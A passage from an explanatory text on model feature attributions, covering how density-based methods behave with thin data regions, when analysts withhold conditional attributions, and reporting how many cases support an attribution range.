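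The same happens for ordinary targets if the region is thin. Taufiq and colleagues found that their attributions behaved much like conditional ones at a correlation of 0.99. In another experiment, the attributions of an unused feature moved away from zero once the researchers shrank the region to 80% of the data. A larger region avoids this but includes more of the unrealistic inputs the method is meant to exclude.

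### Withholding the attribution

Neither density-based method gives the conditional attribution of a single feature at its exact value. If the analyst needs that attribution and the estimates also disagree on the main claim, the analyst should withhold it. The target (3, −3, 10) is a clear case, because almost all the credit for *x₃* came from the target's own row.

Withholding an attribution also leaves unusual people without an explanation, and they may have the most reason to ask for one. The analyst can still give an attribution for a well-supported group of features, or a marginal or baseline attribution as long as it is labelled as an account of how the model responds to its inputs. An organisation that withholds attributions should record how often it does so and for whom, because most of the cases may come from a small minority of its customers.

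If the main claim holds and the analyst reports a range, the analyst should also report how many cases support it. For the van, the analyst could add that the range is based on the six vans with the most similar mileage, only three of which are a close match. The fleet manager can then see how little evidence there is, which would not be clear from the range alone.
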